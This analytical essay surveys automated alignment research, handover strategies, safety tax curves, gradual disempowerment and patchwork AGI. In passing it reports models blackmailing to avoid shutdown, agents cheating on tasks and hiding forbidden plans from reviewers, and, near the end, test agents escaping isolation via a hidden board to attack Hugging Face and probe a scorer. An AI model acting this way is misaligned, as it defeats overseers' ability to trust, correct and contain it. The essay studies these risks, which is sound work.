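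Leike's argument compares two routes, so it doesn't show that either would succeed. He acknowledged at the start that by the time a system contributes much to alignment, it may also be speeding up the development of its successors. Most alignment experiments resemble ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. He thought the speedup would happen whether or not anyone pursued his plan.

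### Train, check, hand over, repeat

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan as a sequence of agents. People and copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which helps assess Agent N+2, and people do a smaller share of the work each time.

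Developers first have to train an agent, Agent 0, that can do research and isn't scheming, because a scheming one could sabotage everything after it. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports encouraging evidence that this is possible. Several models of early 2025 cheated or lied, and most would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then made some training data aimed at this behaviour, and its rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike's main measure is the automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He calls it the best measure available but very imperfect.

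The agent must also become a useful researcher before it becomes too dangerous to use. Carlsmith expects this order because he thinks any AI that could escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts. This order is less obvious when an AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity weeks after reporting that its agents still failed at many research tasks. Hacking ability alone is not enough to take over, but developers could plausibly have to contain a dangerous system that isn't yet good at research.

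Next, people have to check the agent's work. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that alignment research has many tasks of this harder kind, because researchers can measure only substitutes for alignment, such as honesty in tests, and then have to judge what the results imply about alignment itself.

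An agent could get this wrong without scheming. If developers train it to win human approval, the errors that survive will tend to be those that people miss, and some may be unlike human errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

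Even sound studies can mislead people who combine their results wrongly. Suppose each of ten studies has a two-in-three chance of exposing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, a schemer's chance of passing all ten is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption about how such models work, in which case none would expose a schemer, its chance of passing rises to about 1 in 20. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. A commenter raised this problem under Leike's 2026 post, and Leike agreed that it was a worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions.

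As the checks succeed, people hand over more tasks. Carlsmith points out that they could still oversee the research, stepping in only when they see a problem. This works if they still put in enough effort to catch the mistakes that matter. Leike says that decisions based on research taste now take up a very small fraction of his team's research time. Suppose the fraction is 5%. If agents did the other 95% instantly, the same people could get through 20 times as much research, but they would spend all their time judging work they hadn't done themselves, and might start to approve it too quickly. Leike suggests that agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. Replication would catch flukes but miss any error that every replication repeats.

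The cycle then repeats with a more capable agent. It can continue only if the gap between generations is small enough for Agent N to do the research that Agent N+1 requires. The assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's own research. A team that can't find a way to align the next agent at least knows it has failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded and deploys a misaligned system. Leike admits it isn't clear how to get far beyond human level, but says "that's for the automated researcher to figure out".

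### Ten failures with a score

AI can already do some of this research when the goal is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten known faults in other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

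Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was its improvement over the original model's result, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, scores 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following did not count.

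The researchers also used a hidden benchmark and Petri, a tool for automated audits, to check whether the repairs worked beyond the tests the agents were optimising. For all ten faults, the model repaired with the top-ranked method scored better than the original on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and Petri audits showed an improvement for almost every fault. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. An agent therefore needs several good measures of a fault, and in this study people had to supply them.

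For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The human participants may also have been weaker than researchers at leading AI companies, who may have more time and resources. The team treats the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and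 people refine what the agents find.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in 30 further runs. Human ideas may still have helped, because every agent began with a survey of human research. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods built on one published approach. The agents seem to have been good at selecting, combining and tuning known techniques, which is valuable but is only part of research.

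They also cheated occasionally, with 39 confirmed cases in 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the team's reported methods came from these attempts. However, the AI that confirmed the cases was Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on, so it may have missed cheating that looked reasonable to the agents.

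The team also tried the repeat step on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability). After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising its results on Petri, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment shows that a weaker model can repair listed faults in a slightly stronger one, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has listed.

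The claim became more modest between versions. Anthropic first published the work on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized".

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a less defined task. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers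 who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, giving one a score of two out of six and the other a score of one. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

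The agents did much worse at deciding what to do. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

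When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. The evidence is still limited. It covers two questions, and the reviewers, who had already chosen their own approaches, knew that AI had written the papers. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so its general ability can't explain the difference. A clear score probably explains much of it. Chen's agents could try an idea and soon learn whether it had worked, so they lost little time on a bad choice. Kirgis's agents had to decide whether a failed experiment discredited the idea or only the experiment, and they had no score that could settle the question. But the studies also used different standards. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a day of human thinking, while Kirgis and colleagues compared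 them with months of human work. Kirgis's agents also had a score of a kind, the AI reviewer's verdict, but they never raised it to an acceptance. A score seems to help only when attempts are quick and the agent can work out how to improve the score.

Human reviewers easily saw the faults in the rejected papers, so these were not the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Better models may stop making these mistakes, and people would then have to judge work whose faults are less obvious. Carlsmith hopes to handle this by first automating the alignment research that people can test by experiment or check by formal proof, and then using it to improve how they check the remaining, conceptual research. Both of Kirgis's questions were largely experimental, so in mid-2026 agents were struggling even with the kind of research Carlsmith would automate first.

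Capability research has more tasks with clear scores than alignment research does, so automation could speed it up more. Chen and colleagues expect that some alignment failures will appear only when an agent works for days. Each attempted fix would then take far longer than their 30-minute training runs.

### Irving on the move past human level

These experiments all used systems that are still worse than good human researchers in important ways. In June 2026 Tom Reed interviewed Geoffrey Irving for the 80,000 Hours Podcast about what might change once systems pass that level. Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and has since co-founded Resolution, a research nonprofit. He describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as similar mixtures of training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models,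 and monitoring them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, because none of the evidence comes from superhuman systems. He expects a "phase shift" when models overtake the people supervising them, and he doubts that earlier data can show how their behaviour will change.

Irving gives an example from around 2022, when he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without racism. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily wrote racist poems. Developers can usually fix such a failure by changing the data or the algorithm, but they have to notice it first, and racist poetry is easy to notice. Irving says he and Dario Amodei already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected good behaviour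 to carry over as models grew. Irving accepts that better models probably generalise better, but he doesn't want to depend on it.

One chatbot from 2022 is weak evidence, and the fall in misbehaviour that Leike reported in 2025 suggests the opposite. But Leike accepts that his evidence also comes from models below human level, so he and Irving mainly disagree about how much to leave to the automated researcher. If Irving is right about the phase shift, the handover postpones the jump, and the people and AIs who eventually make it will also have no data from systems beyond the shift. They will have done more research by then, but its value depends on whether research on weaker systems can predict what stronger ones will do.

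Irving therefore wants band C work done now, through theory and small experiments that imitate the problems of superhuman systems. He also thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI can search for counterexamples and verify proofs. He would slow AI development immediately to allow more time for this work.

### Work that can wait

Steven Byrnes, in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, separates safety work by when people can do it. The endgame is the period just before, or even after, developers have AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some work has to wait until then, because nobody can test the final lines of code before they are written, and people will learn some important facts about these systems only while building them.

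Other work suffers from delay because adding staff later can't speed it up much. Byrnes thinks conceptual research may take years, and persuading other experts of a counterintuitive result can take even longer. It also takes time to build and debug complicated tools and to train new researchers. Early findings can also influence which kind of AI developers choose to build, whereas a warning that their whole approach is wrong may be useless once they have almost finished.

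Byrnes had human researchers in mind, and automated ones would change part of this. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't compress a year of thinking into five weeks, but an AI that thinks ten times faster perhaps could. It could not make a parliament or a sceptical profession change its mind ten times faster, or shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. Even a planner who trusts the handover should therefore start early on laws, agreements between companies and staff training. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few good examples for an AI to learn from, so starting early on collecting them is also worthwhile. It is harder to decide when to do conceptual research, because that depends on how good the automated researchers turn out to be.

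The productivity of late work is no reason to bring the endgame forward, because doing so shortens the preparation time without lengthening the endgame. Byrnes compares an earlier endgame to making every safety researcher hibernate for several years. Suppose researchers would otherwise have ten years to prepare, followed by a two-year endgame. If developers bring the endgame forward by four years, researchers have only six years to prepare, and the endgame still lasts two years.

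This holds only if the endgame would be equally long and equally productive whenever it started. One argument for hurrying, which Byrnes links to Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah, is that spare computing power builds up while people wait, so progress will be faster once the endgame begins. Starting sooner might then make the endgame longer. If one year of endgame work were worth four ordinary years, one extra year would make up for four lost ordinary years. Byrnes replies that this argument requires guessing the order in which obstacles to AI progress will fall. He also thinks there is already more than enough computing power.

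A commenter gives another reason the date might matter. If the endgame began while three companies led the field, perhaps a third of all automated research would go to safety. Two years later there might be eight leading companies, most of them less interested in safety, and the share might be an eighth. If the automated research amounted to 3,000 researcher-years in either case, safety would get 1,000 after an early start and 375 after a late one. People would have to do at least 625 researcher-years of equally useful work during the two-year wait to make up the difference. But the commenter's shares are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the agents are safe enough to use and good at alignment research. Kirgis's results give reason to doubt that they are good at it.

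A weaker version of Byrnes's conclusion still holds. Hurrying certainly leaves less time to prepare, and it helps only if several uncertain guesses are right. Another commenter adds that safety researchers need some progress in AI to have anything to study, and would eventually have run out of useful work if the field had stopped in 2007. This doesn't justify hurrying now, because researchers can already study automated safety research on existing models, as Chen and Kirgis did.

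The target of the handover argument is also harder to distinguish now that related models exist. Leike expects the automated researcher to emerge from many small improvements to today's systems, so people may never be able to identify the first one. A funder who put 90 researcher-years into band B because of the handover argument would be sensible to spend many of them on band A systems, for example on building tests for faults that no test yet covers and measuring how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research.

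## How AI below the threshold changes the problem

AI systems weaker than the first automated researchers could change the world before those researchers arrive. They could shift power between states and companies, or change how people find things out and make decisions, and a plan that suits the world of 2026 might then fail. A funder who supports work on today's AI only to prepare for automated researchers overlooks this possibility. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, Forethought, 2025) makes this argument, which is the main one for spreading work across a range of capability levels. It uses "transformative" broadly enough to include mass unemployment or much better forecasting.

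Vaintrob thinks much discussion of AI risk assumes "present reality + AGI", a world that earlier AI has barely changed. Karnofsky made this assumption deliberately in his nearcast because it makes planning easier. Vaintrob warns that if the assumption is false, most preparation for advanced AI could turn out to be almost worthless. People might then wish they had planned for inadequate governments, sudden and enormous political will, or running large automated research projects.

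### Three paths to advanced AI

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut compare three hypothetical paths. The one closest to Karnofsky's nearcast is a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. The world would then suddenly face extremely advanced and possibly rogue agents, with institutions much as they are now. For this path, Forethought recommends preparing to automate safety research and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown that would lengthen the critical period. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help.

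On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems take on steadily larger tasks and many industries grow quickly. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, while many workers lose their jobs and a few owners become extremely rich. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI is already a major political issue and different groups may hold power. Useful work today would include developing legal and technical rules for human-level agents, such as rules on who pays when an agent signs a bad contract, maintaining a balance of power among people, and keeping liberal governments effective.

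The remaining path is "epistemics first", where "epistemics" refers to how people form beliefs. Developers gradually build AI into how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If this goes well, people who use the right systems will understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale agreements may become possible. A planner who expects this should prepare for ambitious coordination and rely less on how institutions now gather information and make decisions. They should also study how AI assistants could mislead many people at once, and find ways to measure how trustworthy each assistant is.

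Even accurate tools could do harm on this path. A commenter on Vaintrob's post worries that an authoritarian government might get them first and use the better strategic insight they provide to entrench itself, without deceiving anyone. Vaintrob replied that she shares the worry and that who gets access matters as well as how the tools work.

The funder would divide the 100 researcher-years quite differently on each path, though some work would be useful on all of them. A reliable way to tell whether an AI is misleading its user would help people check automated safety research, manage agents at work and choose trustworthy sources of information. A funder who can't tell which path is most likely could start with this kind of work.

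People might also influence which path they are on. Forethought suggests speeding up helpful technologies, such as tools for coordination, so that they arrive before superintelligence. This would help most if a silent explosion is fairly likely but still avoidable. But tools for forecasting, planning and research would also be useful to AI companies, so funding them could speed up the explosion as well as the preparations for it.

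### When a bet on one system would be right

Forethought treats a narrow focus on AGI as an implicit bet on something close to the silent path. It says that either or both of two beliefs could justify this focus. The first is that progress towards AGI will be too fast or too abrupt for weaker AI to change the world much first. The second is that people working on safety now have unusually high leverage on the silent path, because few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be very high, and the world would be familiar enough to plan for.

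The authors doubt the belief about speed because today's systems already seem close to powering important changes, and because technologies rarely advance in large jumps. They accept that adoption takes time but think it can be quick once a technology is good enough. The events of 2026 partly support this view, because AI's hacking ability became a serious strategic concern before AI could automate AI research.

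Smooth progress alone does not guarantee that the world will change before AGI arrives. If businesses took four years to reorganise around a new kind of AI, and AGI came only one year after it, most of the economy would still look familiar when AGI arrived. The world changes beforehand only if the gap between useful AI and the threshold system is long compared with the time people need to adopt that AI.

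Forethought accepts that neglect makes extra work more valuable on the silent path. But it sees extra leverage on the other paths too, and judges that people in the field are often poorly placed to help if AGI arrives suddenly. A funder with close ties to the leading AI companies might reasonably disagree, because on the silent path a few people in those companies would make most of the important decisions. Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because a familiar world is easier to picture, but it doesn't think focusing on that path is clearly wrong.

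### Who should work on the earliest changes

Only people alive today can prepare for the first big change. Those who live through it can still work on later changes, probably in larger numbers and with AI doing much of the labour. Forethought therefore argues that people today have a comparative advantage in working on the earliest changes, meaning that they give up less by doing so than later people would. Forethought also argues that nearer changes are easier to predict and so easier to influence.

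This is a good reason to divide the work between generations, but the right division also depends on how strongly early changes affect later ones. For example, a researcher-year of early work might lower the chance of a bad early change by 0.02 percentage points, while a year of direct work on the threshold system might lower the chance of a later catastrophe by 0.001 points. If a bad early change raises the chance of catastrophe by ten points, the early work lowers that chance by 0.002 points and is twice as valuable as the direct work. If a bad early change raises it by only three points, the early work lowers it by 0.0006 points and the direct work is better. The two are equal at five points. This calculation leaves out the direct harm from the early change, which would favour the early work.

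People working later also need enough time to do their share. Suppose people and AI together will do 10,000 researcher-years of work on the threshold system after the early changes. The funder's 100 researcher-years would then add 1%, and might do more good elsewhere. But if only six months separate the early changes from the threshold, and nobody yet trusts AI with safety research, the later total might be 500 researcher-years, and the funder's 100 would add 20%.

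What people should work on now also depends on the kind of work. In an earlier essay, *Safety tax functions* (2024), Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work can only begin once AI reaches a certain capability, while other work takes time to think through or learn to use. People today should leave the work that can't begin yet to their successors but do the slow work themselves, even when it concerns the last change in the series, for the reasons Byrnes gave about laws, training and conceptual research.

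A planner who correctly predicts an early change still has to find out which policies would improve it. Forethought expects that rapid growth could leave society richer, less corrupt and more willing to pay for safety. It could also bring a growing class of unemployed people, small elites making decisions in secret, and wars over new technology. Economists, unions and regulators will work on growth and jobs anyway, so a funder concerned with long-term risks may find the early changes less neglected than they seem.

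The comparative advantage is therefore real but depends on the change. It is strongest when an early change is close, would strongly affect how people handle later AI, and has few others preparing for it. The paper includes a similar caution that small changes tend to come before big ones, so working on the very earliest could mean working on something minor.

### The safety tax curve

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt graphs how much safety work would be enough to avert the danger at each capability level of a dangerous technology. Some problems have a lasting solution. Engineers protect messages on noisy lines with error-correcting codes, which take little effort to apply once someone has invented them, so the curve of required effort rises and then flattens. In computer security, new systems keep bringing new weaknesses, so the curve keeps rising. Most problems probably combine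 a major difficulty that people solve once with a smaller amount of work that never ends.

Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the work that goes into them, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is total spending on safety divided by total spending on capability. If developers have spent $100 billion on capability, a 10% tax means $10 billion on safety.

Here is one possible curve, with invented numbers. When developers have spent $100 billion on capability, the required tax is 10%, so safety work must total $10 billion. At $200 billion the tax rises to 50%, and safety work must total $100 billion. At $250 billion it peaks at 100%, which requires $250 billion of safety work. The tax then falls and settles at 20% by $2 trillion, when safety work must total $400 billion.

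The 100% figure understates how quickly safety spending must rise just before this peak. As capability spending grows from $200 billion to $250 billion, developers need another $150 billion of safety work, or three dollars for every extra dollar of capability work. A company that split its new spending evenly between the two would fall behind on safety. After the peak, the next $1.75 trillion of capability work requires only another $150 billion of safety work.

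Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the tax's peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak rises, how long it lasts and the tax's final level. He expects a peak in the typical case because a weak technology needs little safety work and a mature one needs only routine precautions, but in between, people also have to research how to make it safe. There could be several peaks, or none higher than the final level if people finish the safety research early.

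Safety is also a matter of degree, so he replaces the single curve with contours, like the height lines on a map, each showing the tax that would keep risk below a certain level. In the invented example, the full 100% tax at the peak might keep the risk at 1%, while a 40% tax might leave it at 10%. Contours lie close together when people understand a danger well and extra safety mostly means more backups. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and a developer who accepts a large tax may still not know what risk remains.

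For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the required tax, meaning the amount of safety work needed, will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which is the lower part of the funder's band C. That period would be the most dangerous only if people failed to do enough of this work. Still, his view supports putting substantial effort into systems just beyond human level. It doesn't support aiming only at the first automated researchers, unless they are the best means of getting through that period.

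*Safety tax functions* adds that particular advances in AI might change the available trade-offs. Earlier systems could raise or lower the peak. If AI halved the work behind each gain in capability but did nothing for safety research, the required tax would double, even if the danger at each capability level stayed the same. If it halved only the safety work, the tax would halve. If automation speeds up capability research first, the peak could rise before it falls. Better coordination tools might leave the peak unchanged but help people agree to do the safety work it requires.

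The graph also treats capability and safety as single quantities, though Cotton-Barratt admits they are not. If developers moved to a new way of building AI, much of the earlier safety work might lose its value, and the total on the graph would then overstate how well prepared they were.

### Harm that accumulates

The safety tax curve links danger to the capability of a technology, but that technology does not have to be general. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* notes that an expert developing a new bioweapon would need only a model with strong biological skills. If AI progress stays uneven, the first risks to whole societies will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Planners can deal with these risks by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous skill, as OpenAI does. That approach works less well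 when the harm comes from many systems together.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

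She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

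The cyberattack triggers this collapse, but the attack is fatal because of the earlier damage. If each of five disruptions removed 15% of a society's remaining ability to absorb shocks, about 44% of the original ability would be left. None of the five would look like a catastrophe, but the society might then collapse from a shock it could once have survived. No single AI system in the story crosses a decisive threshold, so a funder who waited for such a system would not be preparing for this kind of collapse.

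Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, so it is doubtful that this route ends in an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The accumulative route seems better supported as a path to a very great disaster than to an irreversible one. Kasirzadeh allows for this with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential.

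Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. The people in them slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people have historically organised, resisted and changed course. How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Expectations about AI could similarly produce mass movements or sudden political breaks before any advanced system exists. He calls such a break a social singularity.

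Jedlička is right that resistance could interrupt the chain, though Kasirzadeh doesn't ignore it entirely. She describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more surveillance, so opposition can also make matters worse. His argument implies a future that is harder to predict but no safer. It gives planners another reason to consider AI below the threshold, because the expectation of a threshold system could change politics years before the system arrives.

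Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI to address decisive risks, much like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system. She wants research on how social harms combine to get as much attention as research on how superintelligence might fail. Equal attention would be hard to justify on her evidence, because she doesn't estimate how likely either kind of risk is. A smaller sum for monitoring is easier to defend, because the monitoring would also help with ordinary harms.

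### Losing influence to useful machines

A society could also lose control of its future without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that economies, states and cultures still need people. Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the US economy, and for more than a century around 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work.

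If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work, firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Less income then goes to workers, and the economy responds less to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one that depends on their cooperation and on taxing their wages. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Each loss of human influence makes the others harder to reverse, until people can no longer control resources or affect what happens.

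Some of this could begin before capable systems exist. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they may stop investing in training for it, and the shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have little say, from one in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and other necessities. They argue even the milder outcome would be an enormous loss. It could be hard to notice because growth and technology would look excellent.

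The chain doesn't require any AI to seek power or disobey. The result could be the same even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, so making each system safe would not prevent it. This is a serious problem for a strategy that puts all 100 researcher-years into aligning the first automated researchers.

The best reply is that aligned AI would help people respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that people could deal with problems as they emerge. It considers such scenarios about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning by campaigning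 against an economy that let people starve.

One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, admits he isn't certain. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective action problems, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off, get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. He imagines states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other.

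Good advice may not be enough. Suppose ten firms can each gain $5 million by replacing their staff, but every replacement costs each of the ten firms $1 million in lost customers. Whatever the others do, a firm is $4 million better off if it automates, but if all ten automate, each ends up $5 million worse off. An honest AI adviser would tell each firm to automate, unless the advisers could also help the firms reach an agreement and enforce it.

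People could make such agreements more easily while employers and governments still need their work and taxes. A strike or a tax revolt works only if someone depends on the strikers or taxpayers. This weakens the advice to respond as problems emerge, because people could be losing the power to respond at the same time. It favours early work on tax systems, ownership and political institutions, even if gradual disempowerment is much less likely than a takeover. If gradual disempowerment were one-tenth as likely, work on it would deserve the same spending only if each researcher-year did about ten times as much good in that scenario as in a takeover.

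### General ability in groups of weaker agents

Gradual disempowerment requires AI systems that can replace most workers, but each system might not be general on its own. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI. Businesses rarely need the most capable model for a given task, so they buy cheaper agents that are good enough. Developers give these agents different tools and instructions, and the agents' skills come to complement one another. Once the agents share standard ways of communicating, they can find each other and trade or delegate work.

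Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. A fourth agent assigns the work and combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. A network that could do this across enough kinds of work would amount to AGI, even though no single agent in it would qualify as AGI when tested alone. People might still do narrow jobs in the network, such as physical tasks, while the agents set the goals.

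The date would depend on business conditions as well as technology. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If common standards make it cheap, the network could grow faster than the safeguards for it. A better coordinating agent might also suddenly increase what existing agents can do together. A planner who relies on Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity might not anticipate this, because nobody would have trained a larger model.

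A patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how fast new combinations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form within the network. They would test agent economies in closed environments, under market rules designed to limit collective harm, and keep the usual safeguards on each agent.

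The work of coordinating agents is the main reason for doubt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers 260 combinations of models and team designs on six benchmarks, reports that the number of exchanges between agents grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.724. On that trend, ten times as many agents would need about 53 times as many exchanges. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, and attributes the fall to the work of coordinating.

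But exam questions are a poor test of division of labour because a single agent can answer each one, and the agents tested were all copies of one older model. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found diminishing returns as teams grew, but suggests that structured coordination can limit the overhead. These results count against the idea that general ability will appear simply because there are a great many agents, but they don't rule out its appearing in a well-organised network.

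Single agents also may not stay weak long enough for a patchwork of them to reach general intelligence first. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take a person three hours. OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks longer than that. If individual models become general within a few years, people would still have to govern groups of them, so much of the same work would remain useful.

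### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

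The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing at their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest. This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on complementary skills, and tests of one agent at a time would miss it. One agent also acted as a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

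The incident is also relevant to the coordination costs. The 1,200 agents could form about 719,000 pairs, and they exchanged roughly one message or file for every ten pairs. A shared board let each agent read what others had posted without talking to all of them. The agents still duplicated work, but the group was far larger than any in the exam experiments and could sustain projects over several days.

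The attack is much weaker evidence for patchwork AGI. The agents ran on frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so they were not cheap specialists that became general by combining their skills. Wijk and colleagues also didn't compare the group with a single agent that had the same total computing time. The attack happened during one company's tests and subsided within days, so it can't show that many small harms add up to a collapse or that people gradually lose influence.

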